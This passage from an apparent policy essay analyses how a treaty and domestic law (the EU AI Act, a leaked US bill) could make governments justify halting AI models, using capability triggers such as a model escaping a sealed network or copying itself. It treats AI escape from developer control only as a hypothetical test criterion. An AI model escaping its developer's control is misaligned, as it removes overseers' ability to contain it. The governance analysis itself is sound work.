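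A duty to justify binds a state most strongly in this case, because the reason A gives for acting against B applies to A without further argument. Anthropic tried a similar argument on the American government, saying that if officials applied the standard they had used against Fable to the whole industry, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But the government hadn't published a standard, so Anthropic had to guess what it was, and nobody could hold officials to it when the next company released a model.

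A sceptic would expect that if A could choose the test after seeing the results, it would pick one that B's model failed and its own passed. A might also avoid testing its own models at all. The score binds A only if the parties choose the test before they know the results, and if the same outside testers examine every party's most capable models. The test will also go out of date, and a government whose own model has just scored 14 may start claiming that the test is faulty. The parties could let any of them propose a new test, but keep the old one in force until they agree on a replacement.

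### When the dangerous model is A's own

Suppose instead that A announces that one of its own companies has reached the trigger and that it is halting the work. Nobody will accuse A of trying to slow down a rival, and it can show its evidence without exposing a spy. But if only A stops, the danger returns as soon as someone else builds a similar model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up if the United States paused.

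If B stops too, A gains the 27 it expected from averting the danger. If B carries on, A loses its lead, which we assume is worth 15. A therefore expects to benefit from declaring only if it thinks the chance that B will follow is above 15/42, or about 36%. Evidence that persuades B raises this chance. Here the duty would mainly help the two governments coordinate, as Posner and Goldsmith thought legal language could.

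Someone who takes public reasons seriously would expect A to publish enough for B to repeat the test on its own models. A sceptic would expect A to announce a halt mainly when it was already falling behind, since it would then lose least if both sides stopped, and to exempt its military laboratories. B would probably care more about whether A had stopped than about why. B's engineers could use a full account of how the model escaped to build one that does the same, so A would have an honest reason to share some details only with testers.

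### How domestic law makes a government justify blocking a model

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or have the provider withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the Commission asks for access to a model, it must state its legal basis and its reasons. EU law also requires reasons for binding decisions, and a company can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision that lacks adequate reasons. But a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the decision.

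A draft American bill would require the government to prove its case to a judge before halting an AI model. Anthropic had been circulating the bill to members of Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or include the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which could halt a model for 45 days, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

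The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Such a rule would prevent many unjustified halts, but it could also prevent justified ones.

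The bill also makes the government prove more than a capability trigger would. The treaty's standard is whether a model can copy itself, which testers can try to find out, while the bill's is how much harm the model is about to do, which no test can measure. If B's model escaped from a sealed network 12 times out of 20, A would have met the treaty's standard, but a judge applying the bill could still ask who was about to get hurt.

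Hashim thinks the draft shows a company protecting itself from a capricious government. In its June statement, Anthropic had supported letting the government block unsafe models through a process "grounded in technical facts", and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* it had asked for the government to have more legal authority to do so than existing law gave. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

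Anyone who expects to be subject to a halt will probably prefer a demanding standard of proof, while anyone who mainly fears other people's models will prefer a lenient one. Governments therefore have a reason to settle the standard before they know whose model will reach the trigger first. A and B might then accept something between the June letter and the leaked bill, such as a halt that A can start on its own authority but that lapses after 45 days unless A has shown its evidence to someone independent.

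### When A says nothing

In the remaining version of the case, a model in state A reaches the trigger and A says nothing. A duty that applies only to a government declaring a halt doesn't apply to A, just as Article 51 doesn't apply to a government that never claims self-defence.

Suppose carrying on is worth 15 to A. If only its own company has tested the model, p might be 0.1, so A expects to lose 4 and carries on. If outside testers have published a score of 14 and A must explain why it isn't halting, p might be 0.6, so A expects to lose 24 and halts. Most of this change comes from the published score. If A controlled the testing, it could meet the duty by writing that no model had reached the trigger, and few people could contradict it.

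Neither domestic system fully covers this situation. An official panel of scientists can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission may choose whether to use its powers. If it does nothing, the AI Act doesn't require it to publish an explanation. Under the leaked American bill, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The accounts of the draft don't mention any duty for the department to explain why it didn't go to court.

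### What the treaty should require

The case for requiring reasons before A acts depends mostly on the belief that writing them changes decisions. A sceptic would expect A to write the same statement, only a week earlier. Hurd would worry that an early legal argument would win over the doubtful trade minister. But a sceptic would find the requirement useful if supplier countries could keep selling until they received A's reasons, because even a selfish government would then have to provide them. A temporary halt that lapses without evidence would cover emergencies, when A might not have a week.

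A named test is worth having on almost any view. It gives audiences something they can understand, makes false claims easier to expose, and leaves lawyers less room to stretch the conditions for a halt. Hurd's concern still partly applies. Once the parties have agreed that ten successes justify a halt, a government that wants to slow a rival will look for any model that scores ten, however well its company guards it. Companies will also treat a model that scores nine as safe.

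People who think legal reasons are empty talk will care most that A shows its evidence to a reviewer. The supplier countries are good candidates because they can reject A's reasons and refuse the help A needs. They aren't neutral, since they want to sell chips and some depend on A for their defence. Their judgement would be more credible if independent testers examined the model first and reported to all of them. People who think audiences will punish bad reasons anyway may find review less urgent, but the survey experiments on excuses give little support to that view.

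The duty to explain inaction should begin at a score below the trigger, such as eight successes, so that A has to explain itself before the danger becomes acute. The duty would probably do most to restrain A, because governments are more likely to overlook a danger in their own companies' models than in a rival's. But it could also do harm, because if A publishes a respectable argument for carrying on at a score of 14, such as that its company's security is excellent, every other government could copy it. The treaty could limit this by letting A argue only that the result was wrong, and by requiring it to halt while the testers repeat the test.
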